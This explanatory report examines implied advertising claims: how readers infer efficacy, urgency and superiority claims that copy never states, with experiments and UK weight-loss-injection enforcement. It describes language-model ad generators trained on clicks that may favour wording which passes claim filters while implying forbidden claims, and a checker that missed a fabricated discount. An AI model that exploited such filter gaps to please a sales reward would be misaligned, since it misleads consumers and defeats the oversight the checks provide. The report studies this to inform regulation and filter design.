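# Implied advertising claims that pass automated claim filters when copy is optimised for sales

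## What is an implied claim, and what does a claim filter check?

Advertisements usually lead readers to believe more than the words state. Regulators therefore distinguish the claims a seller states from the claims readers infer, and they hold sellers responsible for both. This distinction matters more now that language models write a lot of advertising copy. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese search company Baidu all run such systems, which produce so much copy that people can read only a sample. Only claim filters, meaning any automated checks that copy must pass before publication, screen the rest. Most filters check for forbidden words, statements that the product data do not support, or both. Copy can pass both checks and still leave readers with a belief that the seller is not allowed to state. If that belief helps to sell the product, a system that learns from sales will tend to favour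 the wording that creates it.

### Express claims, implied claims and implicature

An advertisement states an express claim outright, while an implied claim is one that readers infer from what the advertisement says. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates most American advertising, illustrates the difference with a fictional mouthwash. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim. "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same thing, because a reasonable reader will conclude that killing those germs prevents colds.

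Pictures can also imply claims. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* describes an advertisement for a children's drink in which the straw curls around a girl like a barrier while another child sneezes towards her. FTC staff think the image probably implies that the drink protects against colds. The straw is a cue, meaning any word, image, price, name or layout feature that prompts an implied claim. The takeaway is what the reader comes to believe the advertisement has told them.

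Linguists describe the gap between wording and takeaway more exactly by distinguishing entailment from implicature. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so "the tub holds 30 servings" entails "the tub holds more than 20 servings". An implicature is something listeners infer from the words and the context, and the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "Jo ate some of the cake". Most people conclude that Jo left some, because a speaker who knew the cake was gone would have said "all". Yet the speaker can cancel that inference by adding "In fact, Jo ate all of it". An entailment can't be cancelled this way, so "the tub holds 30 servings; in fact it holds 15" is a contradiction.

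Implied claims in advertising mostly behave like implicatures. The mouthwash seller could add "though we have never shown that it prevents colds" without contradicting himself, but he has little reason to.

Software that tests for entailment usually labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The label depends on what the builder means by entailment. In the test set that Jeretič and colleagues built, the step from "some" to "not all" is neutral under strict logic but an entailment under a reading that includes implicature. They also cite an influential early definition, under which a text entails whatever a typical human reader would think most likely true. This report uses "entailment" in the strict sense, in which the second statement must be true if the first is.

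### Evidence and puffery

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must hold for an objective claim, whether express or implied. The FTC explains that a seller who advertises that two out of three doctors recommend a painkiller needs a reliable survey of doctors before the advertisement runs. British rules are similar. *Matters of opinion*, advice from the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the UK's non-broadcast advertising code, calls for documentary evidence to support any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective. So even a true claim may not be allowed if the seller cannot prove it.

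Puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that reasonable consumers do not take as fact, needs no such proof. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives "We have the best pizza in the world" as a likely example. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on its context. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) describes a seller who argued that "electronic miracle", its phrase for a television antenna, was puffery. The Commission disagreed because, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would make readers more inclined to believe that the antenna was better than its rivals. CAP notes that the UK's Advertising Standards Authority likewise refused to treat "friction free shaving" as an obvious exaggeration, because people shopping for razors would expect a shave without irritation or cuts. Both regulators considered how consumers would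 understand the phrase in context, which is also the starting point for the law's wider test of an advertisement's net impression.

### From product record to sales feedback

An automated advertising system usually consists of a product record, generator, word list, entailment check, policy review, publication and sales feedback, in that order. Companies sometimes merge or reorder these stages.

The product record holds the verified data on contents, price, stock and test results that the system checks copy against. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that looks up the titles and descriptions of products matching a shopper's search term. Baidu's system, described in *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), relies on the advertiser's landing page, the web page that opens when someone clicks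 the advertisement. A landing page is itself sales copy, so checking an advertisement against it can establish only that the two agree, not that their claims are true.

Next, the generator, a language model, turns the record into candidate copy. Amazon's generator typically produces 12 headlines and three descriptions for each search term. Meta's produces variations of the advertiser's own text for the advertiser to choose from.

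The word list comes next because it takes few resources to run. It blocks listed words, phrases or text patterns without assessing their meaning. Amazon's list bars "sale", "discounts" and "clearance", a rule that Liu and colleagues describe as a guard against misleading price impressions.

An entailment check then tests whether the product record entails each statement in the copy. Under Wei and colleagues' standard, anything the description presents as an advantage of the product "must be strictly entailed by the landing page information". A second language model applies that standard from a written rubric and returns a pass or a fail with an explanation, which the generator uses to revise its draft. On 200 random examples, the grading models agreed with human annotators more than 80% of the time, which is good enough to be useful but leaves room for a fair number of errors.

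Policy review covers rules that are hard to reduce to a list. At Baidu, more than 100 rules and a set of trained models screen the finished text, with stricter criteria for sensitive subjects. Health advertisements may not make claims about treatment, diagnosis or medication without sufficient evidence. Wei and colleagues report that this stage deletes 4.3% of their system's health descriptions each day. Amazon's reviewing model instead scores copy mainly on its relevance to the search and on whether it is too narrow. Human reviewers there accepted about 97% of 150,000 generated texts. Nearly half of the rejections were for irrelevance, and about 14% were for overclaiming.

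Baidu stores the approved descriptions. For each search, a ranking model then picks the combination of title, description and image to put forward, so approved descriptions compete with one another for readers.

The last stage feeds the results back. A conversion reward is a score for copy based on observed or predicted clicks or purchases. If 1,000 people see a line and 30 click on it, its click-through rate is 3%, and a model trained on many such results can predict the rate for a new line. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Meta's generator on clicks. They would have preferred purchases, but these are too sparse to give a steady signal. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another Baidu system, whose reward is more closely tied to sales because it includes the predicted rate at which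 people who see an advertisement click on it and then convert. Amazon's team fed some results back by hand. After a live test, they saw that the successful advertisements contained calls to action and the shopper's own search words, and they added both to the system's guidelines.

Nobody can tell from a click what the person who clicked believed.

### A magnesium powder

Suppose a company sells a magnesium powder. Its product record lists 200 mg of magnesium per serving, 30 servings per tub, a price of £18 and 412 units in stock. The sale has no deadline. The company has not run a sleep trial or compared the powder with rival powders. Its compliance team therefore forbids claims that the powder improves sleep, that time or stock is short, or that the powder is better than its rivals.

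The generator produces three pieces of copy.

| Copy | Literal support in the record | What a reader comes to believe |
|---|---|---|
| "30 servings, 30 evenings", beside a photograph of a sleeping woman | 30 servings per tub | Taking the powder in the evening improves sleep (efficacy) |
| "412 left" | 412 units in stock | The powder is about to run out, so it is best to buy now (urgency) |
| "200 mg in every serving. Why settle for less?" | 200 mg per serving | Rival powders contain less magnesium, or are worse (superiority) |

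"30 servings, 30 evenings" is nearly pure arithmetic, assuming one serving a day, which few readers would dispute. The sleep claim comes from the photograph and the use of "evenings" instead of "days", and removing only one of these cues might not remove the claim. In the FTC guidance, staff make a similar point about an invented supplement called "Cold Away", whose advertisement shows people sneezing. They write that even without the name and pictures, the advertisement's line about nose and throat health in winter would still suggest that the product prevents colds.

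In "412 left", the number is accurate, but the word "left" suggests that stock is running low. "412 in stock" reports the same number without suggesting this. Whether 412 tubs is a small stock depends on how fast they sell, which the record doesn't show. A shop that sells five a day has enough for almost three months.

"Why settle for less?" implies that a shopper who buys elsewhere gets less, although as a question it asserts nothing that could be true or false. Linguists call this kind of implied assumption a presupposition. Jeretič and colleagues note that presuppositions generally survive when a speaker turns a statement into a question. For example, "Did Jordan eat some of the cake?" still presupposes that there is a cake. In its statement on food advertising, the FTC wants comparative claims to make the basis of comparison clear, but this line doesn't specify what the shopper would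 get less of, name a rival, or give a figure for one.

The cancellation test works on all three. Without contradicting the copy, the seller could add that nobody has tested the powder for sleep, that a new delivery arrives every Monday, or that several rivals also contain 200 mg. The addition about rivals would sound the oddest because it conflicts with what the question presupposes.

The company lacks substantiation for the forbidden claims, but they could still be true. Magnesium might help some buyers sleep, and some rival powders may well contain less of it. Urgency is a partial exception. The record shows that the offer has no deadline, so a reader who thinks time is running out is wrong.

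### How this differs from fabrication

Fabrication is a different fault, in which the copy states something that the record contradicts, such as "400 mg per serving" on the magnesium tub. Engineers usually also count statements that have no basis in the record. *DeepGen* (2022), a paper on Microsoft's search ad generator, gives "Free Shipping" and "15% Discount" as typical examples, popular phrases that the model produced although neither was on the landing page. Checks for sensitive phrases, brand names and web domains removed about 15% of the generated copy. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey of the field, cites a 2022 estimate by Wei and others that roughly 5 to 10% of generated texts contained unfaithful material.

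Lawyers make a similar distinction between advertisements that are literally false and those that are impliedly false. The law firm Venable gives the example of an impliedly false advertisement for a food that is truthfully "cholesterol free" but raises the eater's cholesterol. Proving implied falsity generally takes a consumer survey, whereas a checker needs only the copy and the record to find a fabrication.

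Even so, checkers miss some fabrications. Wei and colleagues give an example from an advertisement for electric pianos. The first draft offered free shipping, which the checking model flagged as missing from the advertiser's information. The generator replaced it with door-to-door delivery, which the page did mention. Both drafts also promised a limited-time discount. The landing-page text in the paper mentions neither a discount nor a time limit, yet the checker did not flag the promise, and it stayed in the final version. Unless the paper shows only part of the page, the discount was fabricated, and a more careful comparison would have caught it.

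Some cases are borderline. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), human reviewers checked generated copy against a fixed list of selling points. One product's list included "Smart Eye Care Mode", but the generator wrote "Blue Light Protection", and the reviewers rejected the line because that feature was not on the list. If the generator had kept the original phrase, the line would have met their factuality rule, and many parents would still have inferred that the product protects against blue light.

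## How do readers come to believe what an advertisement never says?

Readers treat an advertisement much like any other remark. They assume it has a point, and if the words alone don't supply one, they infer one. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this habit in 1975. As Marcu (1994) explains in *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities*, Grice thought that people in conversation cooperate by default and follow a handful of maxims. They avoid saying what they believe is false or have too little evidence for (quality), give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (manner). Grice meant the maxims as assumptions that listeners make about speakers, not as rules of good behaviour. When a remark seems to break one, the listener looks for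 an unstated meaning that would be consistent with it.

In an example from Unger and Buschmeier's *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), Peter asks Mary whether she wants coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. Her reply doesn't literally answer him, but Peter assumes that it must, so he looks for a premise that connects it to his question. He finds "coffee is an energising drink" and concludes that she doesn't want coffee. Mary stated neither the premise nor the conclusion. Unger and Buschmeier use relevance theory, a later development of Grice's ideas, in which listeners try the easiest interpretation first and stop once the remark seems worth their attention. Coffee comes to mind before cola or tea because Peter has just mentioned it.

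### The magnesium powder, step by step

A shopper who reads "30 servings, 30 evenings" learns how long a tub lasts, but not why the seller counts in evenings. The time of day is relevant only if it matters to this product, so she needs a premise that explains why it does. The photograph of a sleeping woman readily suggests that people take magnesium to sleep better, and "evenings" then makes sense as advice on when to take the powder. If she also assumes that the seller has adequate evidence, as the maxims of quality suggest, she comes to believe that the powder works.

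She wants one tub, so whether the warehouse holds 412 or 4,000 matters to her only if the stock might run out before she decides. When she reads "412 left", she therefore assumes that it might.

In the third piece of copy, "200 mg in every serving" is informative by itself. "Why settle for less?" is relevant only if the reader might otherwise get less, most likely by buying another brand. She accepts that other brands contain less, although she may never have looked at their labels.

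Readers hold some of these conclusions more firmly than others. Peter can be nearly certain that Mary is refusing coffee, but less sure that she would also refuse tea. Unger and Buschmeier call these strong and weak implicatures and stress that no sharp line separates them. The photograph of the sleeping woman likewise suggests quite strongly that the powder helps with sleep, and more weakly that it works on the first night or is safe to take every night. Two shoppers can therefore infer different claims from it.

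Grice also observed that an implicature usually survives rewording, because it depends more on what the speaker said than on the exact words. "A month of evenings in one tub", beside the same photograph, would still imply better sleep. "412 left" is less typical, because much of its urgency depends on the word "left".

### The main forms

Several kinds of wording repeatedly prompt these inferences. The table shows a line the magnesium seller might use for each, with the lines grouped by the forbidden claim they would imply.

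| Implied claim | Form | Example | What the reader supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Hedged verb | "Can help you drift off" | It will help me drift off |
| Efficacy | Juxtaposed statements | "Stop lying awake. Take magnesium." | Magnesium stops people lying awake |
| Efficacy | Euphemism | "For your wind-down" | It treats poor sleep |
| Efficacy | Image | A sleeping woman | She took the powder |
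| Urgency | Presupposition in a question | "Will you get yours in time?" | There is a deadline |
| Urgency | Half-truth by omission | "412 left", with a delivery due on Monday | No more are coming |
| Superiority | Comparison with no stated rival | "More magnesium in every scoop" | More than other brands |
| Superiority | True but irrelevant fact | "Our magnesium is caffeine-free" | Other magnesium isn't |

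The sorting is approximate, because a half-truth or an image can support any of the three claims. A picture of an almost empty shelf, for example, would imply urgency.

Hedged verbs are hard to explain on Grice's account. Harris, in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, gives the example "Our toothpaste fights cavities", which doesn't say that the toothpaste prevents them. By the maxims of quantity, a reader should reason that a seller who could have written "prevents" would have done so, and conclude that the toothpaste doesn't prevent cavities, just as people take "some of the cake" to mean "not all of it". Yet people who read advertisements often remember the stronger claim. Harris's explanation is that people interpret a sentence using a schema, an organised body of knowledge about the kind of thing it describes. Many people who hear that a prisoner was able to escape later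 remember hearing that he escaped, because prisoners who can escape usually do. Similarly, people know that toothpaste is meant to prevent cavities, so they remember "fights" as "prevents".

Juxtaposition relies on a similar habit. Harris's example is "Don't catch colds this winter. Take our pills." The two instructions are separate, but the reader supplies a causal link between them. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky called this an invited inference. Someone who mentions one event and then another encourages listeners to think that the first caused the second, without saying so.

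Euphemism works by leaving the reader only one sensible interpretation. Someone who sees a powder sold "for your wind-down" will assume it aids sleep, because there is little else a bedtime powder could plausibly do. Sellers have the most reason to write this way when a rule stops them from naming the product or the condition, as with British advertisements for weight-loss injections, which the next section examines.

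Images can lead readers to believe a claim that isn't in the text. Course notes on John McCall's "Deceptive Advertising" mention bottled water that comes from a city supply but has mountains on the label. Most buyers would probably conclude that the water comes from the mountains, even if the text on the bottle doesn't mention its source.

An advertisement can make a comparison without naming a rival. Harris's example is "Ogo Detergent will make your clothes cleaner", which would be true if the seller meant cleaner than washing them with coal dust would. Readers assume the comparison is with other detergents, because that would be useful to a shopper. A question can also imply a claim. Harris's example, "Isn't fine quality leather important for your family's shoes?", invites the answer yes and leaves readers to assume that these shoes are made of it.

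True but irrelevant facts also tend to imply superiority. The course notes on McCall give the example of "cholesterol free" potato chips. Cholesterol comes from animal products, so chips fried in vegetable oil contain practically none, whoever makes them. A reader who assumes that the seller is being informative will take the phrase to describe a difference between brands. Labels mislead in this way as readily as advertisements do, so *Deception by implication* (Hastak and Mazis, 2011) covers both in its typology of truthful but misleading claims. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and people can do it inadvertently, as *When intents to educate can misinform* (Powell, Bian and Markman, 2020) discusses.

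In *Half-truths*, a paper on securities law, Langevoort defines a half-truth as a literally true statement that misleads because it omits a material fact. Statistics can easily mislead in this way. Harris points out that "75% of the doctors recommend our brand" could be true even if the company had asked only four doctors, all of them relatives of the manufacturer.

Harris's examples, like most of the experiments, are about how well a product works or how it compares with others. None of the forms on his list concerns urgency, so the account of "412 left" above rests more on Grice's reasoning than on evidence from shoppers.

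In *The Language of Television Advertising* (1982), Geis distinguished two ways commercials use language. One works without any conscious evaluation by the viewer, for instance by repeating the product's name many times with little argument. The other presents claims and relies on the viewer to weigh them. Implied claims mostly belong to the second kind, since a viewer who pays no attention to "fights cavities" won't strengthen it into "prevents cavities". Geis considered what a viewer could be expected to understand as well as what the advertiser said, which is close to regulators' approach.

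### What the experiments found

Harris, a psychologist at Kansas State University, published the classic experiment in 1977. His laboratory typically used 24 short commercials for fictitious products, each in two versions. One version asserted the critical claim: "Taking Eradicold Pills as directed will get you through a whole winter without colds." The other implied it by splitting it into two sentences: "Get through a whole winter without colds. Take Eradicold Pills as directed." Each student heard 12 asserted claims and 12 implied ones, and a second group heard the same commercials with the versions swapped, so differences between products could not explain the result. The students then rated 48 sentences from 1 (false) to 5 (true), based on their memory of the commercials. Half of the sentences paraphrased the critical claims, and the rest were controls that were false or impossible to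 judge.

Harris reports that the students made the expected inferences and remembered them as facts. They often could not tell whether they had heard a claim stated directly or implied. His group later found the same pattern with real radio and television commercials.

A follow-up by Harris, McCoy and colleagues (1987), *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength*, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. The researchers put 16 slogans into a story about a drive through traffic, where they appeared on the radio, billboards and park benches. Each of 103 students read eight asserted slogans, such as "Eradicold cures the flu", and eight implied ones, such as "Eradicold fights the flu". The students then filled in blanks where the key words had been and answered multiple-choice questions.

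| Average out of eight slogans | After asserted slogans | After implied slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the asserted claim in the blank | 2.17 | 1.86 |
| Wrote the implied claim in the blank | 1.38 | 2.06 |
| Chose a claim of the wrong strength | 2.67 | 3.58 |

Students who had read "fights" wrote something like "cures" almost as often as students who had read "cures", and the small difference was not statistically significant. In the multiple-choice test they picked an asserted claim for about 45% of the implied slogans. Harris and colleagues write that the opposite error was rare, but their own figures show that students picked an implied claim for a third of the asserted slogans. The errors did lean towards the stronger claim, but many were probably due to poor memory. Two smaller experiments, with 39 and 35 students, gave each group only one of the tests and no task beforehand. The pattern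 was the same, so a few minutes of forgetting can't be the cause. Harris, Trusty and colleagues (1989), in *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims*, again found that students often recognised implied claims as asserted ones and seldom made the reverse mistake.

*Deception by implication* (Burke, DeSarbo and colleagues, 1988) more directly measured people's beliefs about a brand and their intention to buy it, which are distinct from each other and from misremembering a slogan. The study used a computer to assemble advertisements for invented brands of ibuprofen. Some made claims that implied unrealistically good performance, while others gave either true information about the same attribute or none. Claims that expanded on a literal truth increased false beliefs about the brand, and people also liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy it. Qualifying the claims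 weakened these effects but did not remove them. Although the study measured intentions rather than purchases, it is the most useful of the early experiments for anyone worried about copy optimised for sales, because it connects the false belief to the wish to buy.

### A later test with a control advertisement

For *Clinically studied or clinically proven*, Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) recruited 316 adults online and showed them a real magazine advertisement for a brain-health supplement. One version described the ingredients as "clinically proven". Another described them as "clinically studied", which is true of any ingredient that someone has tested, even one that failed the test. A control version used neither phrase. Participants looked at the advertisement for a minute, spent another minute rearranging digits, and then chose the phrase they had seen from five options.

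Of those who had seen "studied", 49% chose an option with the word "proven", but so did 50% of those who had seen neither phrase and 56% of those who had seen "proven". The result therefore does not cleanly replicate Harris. Only 26% of all participants chose the right option, against 20% for pure guessing, and those who were right were no more confident than those who were wrong.

So the word "studied" created little or none of the false memory. Murphy and colleagues suggest that people relied on their general expectations of such advertisements. Other parts of the page may also have contributed, since all three versions carried a photograph of a doctor, the product line "Dr. Formulated Brain Health" and a slogan about sharpening memory. Depending on the group, between 63% and 83% of participants correctly remembered whether there was a doctor. Because every version included these cues,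 the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of general expectations. Under either explanation, changing one word of the copy would have made little difference to what readers remembered. Harris's experiments had no version without a claim, so expectations or other cues could also explain some of his effect.

Evidence from online advertising is thin. Murphy and colleagues ran their study online, but participants saw a magazine page for a full minute, far longer than most people look at an advertisement in a feed. In Gupta's *The Impact of Direct and Implied Claims in Advertising* (2025), participants judging claims on a computer were less accurate with implied claims than with direct ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. They also took clearly longer to judge implied claims. If implied claims take more effort to assess, people scrolling quickly may assess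 them badly, but these studies did not test that.

### Do readers discount advertising?

One objection is that Grice described cooperative conversation, and advertisers aren't cooperative. Readers know that advertisers want to sell something, so a sensible reader should take "fights cavities" as the weak claim it is.

With an implied claim, the reader does the last step of the reasoning herself, and Harris found that people often seem not to realise that they, rather than the speaker, supplied the information. Readers can more easily discount a claim when there is a statement to doubt, as in Harris's example of jeans that will make the wearer fly off into the sunset, which is false but misleads nobody. People also mistake their own inferences for statements outside advertising. Chan and McDermott, in *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, describe people who hear that a flimsy shelf "weakened"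 under the weight of some books and later remember hearing that it "broke". People ordinarily understand language this way, and would have to deliberately stop doing so when reading advertisements. Burke and colleagues' results suggest that many don't, since their participants came away with false beliefs and a stronger inclination to buy.

Careful reading protects people from some kinds of implied claim but not others. In *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, Johar (1995) found that comparisons with no stated rival deceived more involved consumers, who care more about the advertisement and read it more carefully, because they completed the comparison as they read. Claims with an inconspicuous qualification deceived only the less involved consumers, because noticing the qualification took careful reading.

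Johar's work also gives the sceptic a better argument, which is that some of the effect in the older experiments may come from the test sentences. Less involved consumers may complete a comparison only when the researcher asks about it, and they then look deceived although the advertisement had little effect on them. A question such as "Is Ogo better than other detergents?" can prompt the inference it is supposed to detect. Anyone who runs a copy test, a controlled survey of what people take from an advertisement, has to guard against this.

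### Warnings and training

Harris reports that students who only heard or read instructions about avoiding unwarranted inferences did no better on the memory test than students who received no instructions. Training worked better. Students learned the misleading forms and practised spotting them in sample advertisements, and the experimenter made sure that each person answered aloud at least once. Harris thought this active practice was very important.

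Bruno and Harris (1980), in *The effect of repetition on the discrimination of asserted and implied claims*, compared such a session with one of similar length on an unrelated topic. When participants heard the same advertisements again two, seven and nine days later, they increasingly recognised the implied claims as implied and rated them as less true than the asserted ones. The result is encouraging, but the participants had heard these advertisements before, and telling implied claims from asserted ones in a test is easier than remembering to do so in a shop. It would also be impractical for a seller to train every customer.

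Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, found that repeated warnings helped older adults remember in the short term that a claim was false, but three days later the repetition had made them more likely to remember it as true. The claim had become familiar, and they had forgotten the context in which they met it. Those warnings concerned claims that people had read, so a correction such as "not shown to improve sleep" might work differently on shoppers who had only inferred the claim. It could also introduce the idea to shoppers who hadn't inferred it.

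## What happened when British advertisers could not name weight-loss injections?

Most of the experiments on implied claims used invented products, and many of the readers were students. British advertising for weight-loss injections is a real case on a much larger scale. Companies may supply these medicines but may not advertise them to the public. Regulation 284 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 prohibits any advertisement "likely to lead to the use of a prescription-only medicine", and rule 12.12 of CAP's advertising code applies the same ban. A pharmacy or online clinic may promote a consultation with a prescriber, but not the medicine the prescriber might supply.

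The forbidden claim here, that a clinic supplies weight-loss injections, is usually true, unlike the claims about the magnesium powder. The case is therefore better evidence of how an unstated claim gets past a ban than of how implied claims deceive people.

### Eighty advertisements out of 10,000

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces CAP's code, warned the trade about these medicines in December 2024. In December and January, CAP staff contacted 20 advertisers whose advertisements named the drugs. By early March 2025, five of them were still naming the drugs.

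Between February and June 2025, the ASA captured more than 20,000 advertisements from 35 pharmacies it considered a high priority. About 10,000 were for weight-loss treatments, and only 80 of those named a drug such as Wegovy or Mounjaro. The ASA put compliance with this part of the rules at over 99%. It said most of the advertisements instead showed injection pens or strongly implied the medicines. A word list of only the drug names would have blocked the 80 and passed the rest.

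The figures don't establish whether advertisers switched from names to hints when the ASA cracked down, because the ASA did not publish the share of advertisements that relied on hints before its warning. At least two of the advertisements it later ruled against, for the providers SemaPen and Voy, avoided the usual drug names as early as October 2024.

### The SemaPen ruling

In July 2025 the ASA published rulings against nine advertisers to establish that the ban also covers indirect references. One ruling concerned a Google advertisement with the phrases "Clinically Designed Weight Loss Pen Program" and "SemaPen Makes Weight Loss Easier".

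The ASA objected to two parts of this wording. It considered that consumers would probably understand "Weight Loss Pen" to mean an injectable weight-loss medicine. All such injections are prescription-only, so the phrase promoted a prescription-only medicine even if readers didn't know the injections' legal status or have a particular drug in mind.

The brand name, "Sema", was the other problem. The ASA thought consumers would probably read it in a weight-loss advertisement as short for semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, though the name might suggest nothing on an unrelated product. The landing page also offered "Weight Loss Injections" beside a graphic of a pen, which supported the ASA's interpretation. The ASA took advice from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), but cited no survey of consumers and relied on its own judgement of what they would understand.

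Across the nine rulings, the ASA barred the terms "Weight Loss Injections", "Weight Loss Pen", "Obesity Treatment Jab" and "GLP-1", the name of the hormone these drugs mimic, as well as abbreviated drug names. Advertisements for these treatments could no longer show unbranded injection pens, part of a pen carrying the advertiser's own brand, or vials of liquid.

That September, the ASA published a ruling against Voy that covered more than injections. The wording it quoted from Voy's Google advertisement included "Lose Weight With Medication" and "Limited Time Discount", but did not name a drug or mention a pen or jab.

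Nothing the ASA published about the campaign indicates that software optimised any of this copy. SemaPen said it had given its outside marketing agency the MHRA's guidelines at the start and had not realised the content broke the rules. It accepted responsibility and changed agencies. The ASA used AI to find suspect advertisements, but that is not evidence of how they were written. The ASA also said it was tracking the use of generic phrases to evade detection or the rules, so some advertisers probably chose such wording deliberately. A copywriter who can't name a medicine could easily think of "Weight Loss Pen" without click data.

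### From 7% to 1%

In April, CAP (2026) published an enforcement report on a full year of monitoring. Software flagged advertisements that seemed to break the rules, and people then reviewed them. The report covers a longer period than the ASA's earlier count and a somewhat different group of advertisers.

| | ASA's earlier count | CAP's enforcement report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
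| Advertisers monitored | 35 | 30, later 44 |
| Advertisements captured | Over 20,000 | Over 95,000 |
| Of which for weight loss | 10,000 | About 35,000 |
| Problem counted | 80 named a drug | About 900 likely broke the rules |
| Share of weight-loss advertisements | 0.8% | About 2.6% over the year |

The 900 likely breaches came from 38 of the 44 advertisers. The main problems were drug names, pictures of branded injection pens, and words that implied the medicines, such as "pen" and "GLP-1". When monitoring began, 7% of advertisements were likely breaches. The rate fell to 4% after April 2025, when CAP sent every registered pharmacy an enforcement notice explaining the rules. It fell to 1% after a second notice in September and stayed there through January, although the number of advertisements grew.

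Enforcement very probably caused much of this fall. The rate dropped after each notice, and only one of the 46 advertisers that CAP contacted directly failed to respond. But there was no comparison group, and CAP added 14 advertisers during the year, which could have changed the rate by itself. The figures cover only paid online advertisements. According to the ASA's *Protecting people from harmful ads for weight-loss medicines*, a statement issued with the report, other content carries a higher risk of breaches, especially posts by influencers and affiliates, who promote a company's products for a reward. Some of the promotion may have moved to that content.

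The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If "most" of the 10,000 advertisements showed pens or strongly implied the medicines, more than 5,000 did. Yet CAP found only about 900 likely breaches of any kind in a year that includes the same five months. Neither CAP nor the ASA explains the difference.

By "most of those ads", the ASA may have meant most of the problem advertisements, though its sentence directly follows the count of 10,000. Or CAP may have judged each advertisement by the guidance in force when it appeared. The ASA did not rule out pictures of unbranded pens until July 2025, so CAP may have passed many earlier ones. The number of advertisements that hinted at injections in those months could therefore be between a few hundred and several thousand. The count of 80 that named a drug is much more certain.

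### What readers took from the advertisements

The ASA also commissioned a survey, because counting forbidden cues doesn't reveal what readers believed. *How People Interpret Ads Relating to Prescription-only Weight-loss Medicines* (2026) describes the survey, which 2,000 people aged 18 to 64 took online in December 2025. Each person looked at a weight-loss advertisement and said what it was promoting, first in their own words and then using a list of products and services.

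Across the 12 advertisements in the survey, an average of 10% of people spontaneously thought the advertisement was for weight-loss injections. When shown the list, 29% thought so. The figure for individual advertisements ranged from 9% to 69%. The ASA doesn't say which question this range refers to, but it is almost certainly the one with the list, because the lowest average the range allows is 14% (11 advertisements at 9% and one at 69%), which is above the spontaneous average of 10%.

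Johar warned that a researcher's question can prompt the inference it is meant to detect, which may explain part of the gap between 10% and 29%. Some people may have thought of injections only when they saw them on the list. But the open question probably missed people who had injections in mind and wrote something vaguer, such as "losing weight". The true share who inferred injections could lie anywhere between the two figures, and the ASA reports no control advertisement that would show how many people choose injections whatever they see.

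A drug's brand name was the clearest cue that an advert was for weight-loss injections. Pictures of injector pens were among the strongest cues and could be enough on their own. The words "injection" and "jab" were also cues, as were mentions of the body mass index a customer needs to qualify, particularly beside other hints about weight loss. Several weaker cues depended on what the reader already knew or believed. People who knew roughly what a month's supply costs inferred injections from a price, and people who doubted that diet and exercise could work so fast inferred them from a promise of rapid weight loss. Some current or prospective users recognised the plain branded boxes that certain companies use.

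An advertisement that combined a pen, a promise of rapid weight loss and a price was more likely to suggest injections than one with only general language about managing weight. The effect of tone was less predictable. Some people associated injections with a clinical style, while others thought that an advertiser using a holistic style might also be offering injections, alongside help with diet and exercise.

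CAP's advice to promote the consultation relies on readers noticing the difference between seeing a prescriber and buying a medicine, but many did not. On average, 44% of respondents thought the advertisement was encouraging them to buy the product or service, while 22% thought it was encouraging them to ask a health professional whether the treatment suited them. Only about half knew that the injections need a prescription.

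A month after this survey, CAP measured 99% compliance with its enforcement notice. Both results can be true, because CAP counted advertisements that contained cues it had ruled out, while the survey measured what readers believed. An advertisement could contain none of those cues and still make a large share of readers think of injections. The survey can't show how often that happens, because the ASA hasn't published results for each advertisement or said which of the 12 complied with the rules, and the one that scored 69% may have broken them.

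People who knew more about weight-loss injections were more likely to conclude that an advertisement was promoting them, since they already had the premise that the advertisement left out. The ASA found that 71% of the public had functional or high knowledge of the injections. It expects this interpretation to become more common as knowledge spreads, so unchanged copy can come to imply more over time.

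### Rulings since April 2026

The ASA published 18 rulings on these services between the start of 2025 and early April 2026. It continued to find new kinds of breach, and two of the next cases involved urgency as well as the medicines themselves. LBC's *Ads for online pharmacy banned for promoting weight-loss jabs* reports that in April the ASA ruled against the online pharmacy Juniper for Black Friday advertisements that urged readers to "Run, don't walk". In May the ASA ruled against Voy for emails that put undue time pressure on people considering medication.

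A series of rulings in the summer concerned the pages that advertisements linked to. A Facebook advertisement for Morrisons Clinic, run by the supermarket chain and an online pharmacy, offered a "weight loss service" from £79 a month. It neither named nor showed a medicine. The companies argued that a casual reader would see only general information about the service, and that named treatments appeared only after the reader made an active choice. Anyone who clicked on the advertisement had to choose between "Get started" and "I'd like to switch treatments", and each led to a page that mentioned Mounjaro. The ASA treated those pages as the landing pages and concluded that the advertisement promoted a prescription-only medicine.

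The ASA reached the same conclusion about a Pharmacy Online advertisement whose text merely suggested that "our weight loss programme could be for you". A claim filter therefore has to follow links, since text that is acceptable by itself can break the rules because of what it links to. The rulings are not evidence that such bland copy implies injections, because they do not depend on what readers inferred from the advertisement.

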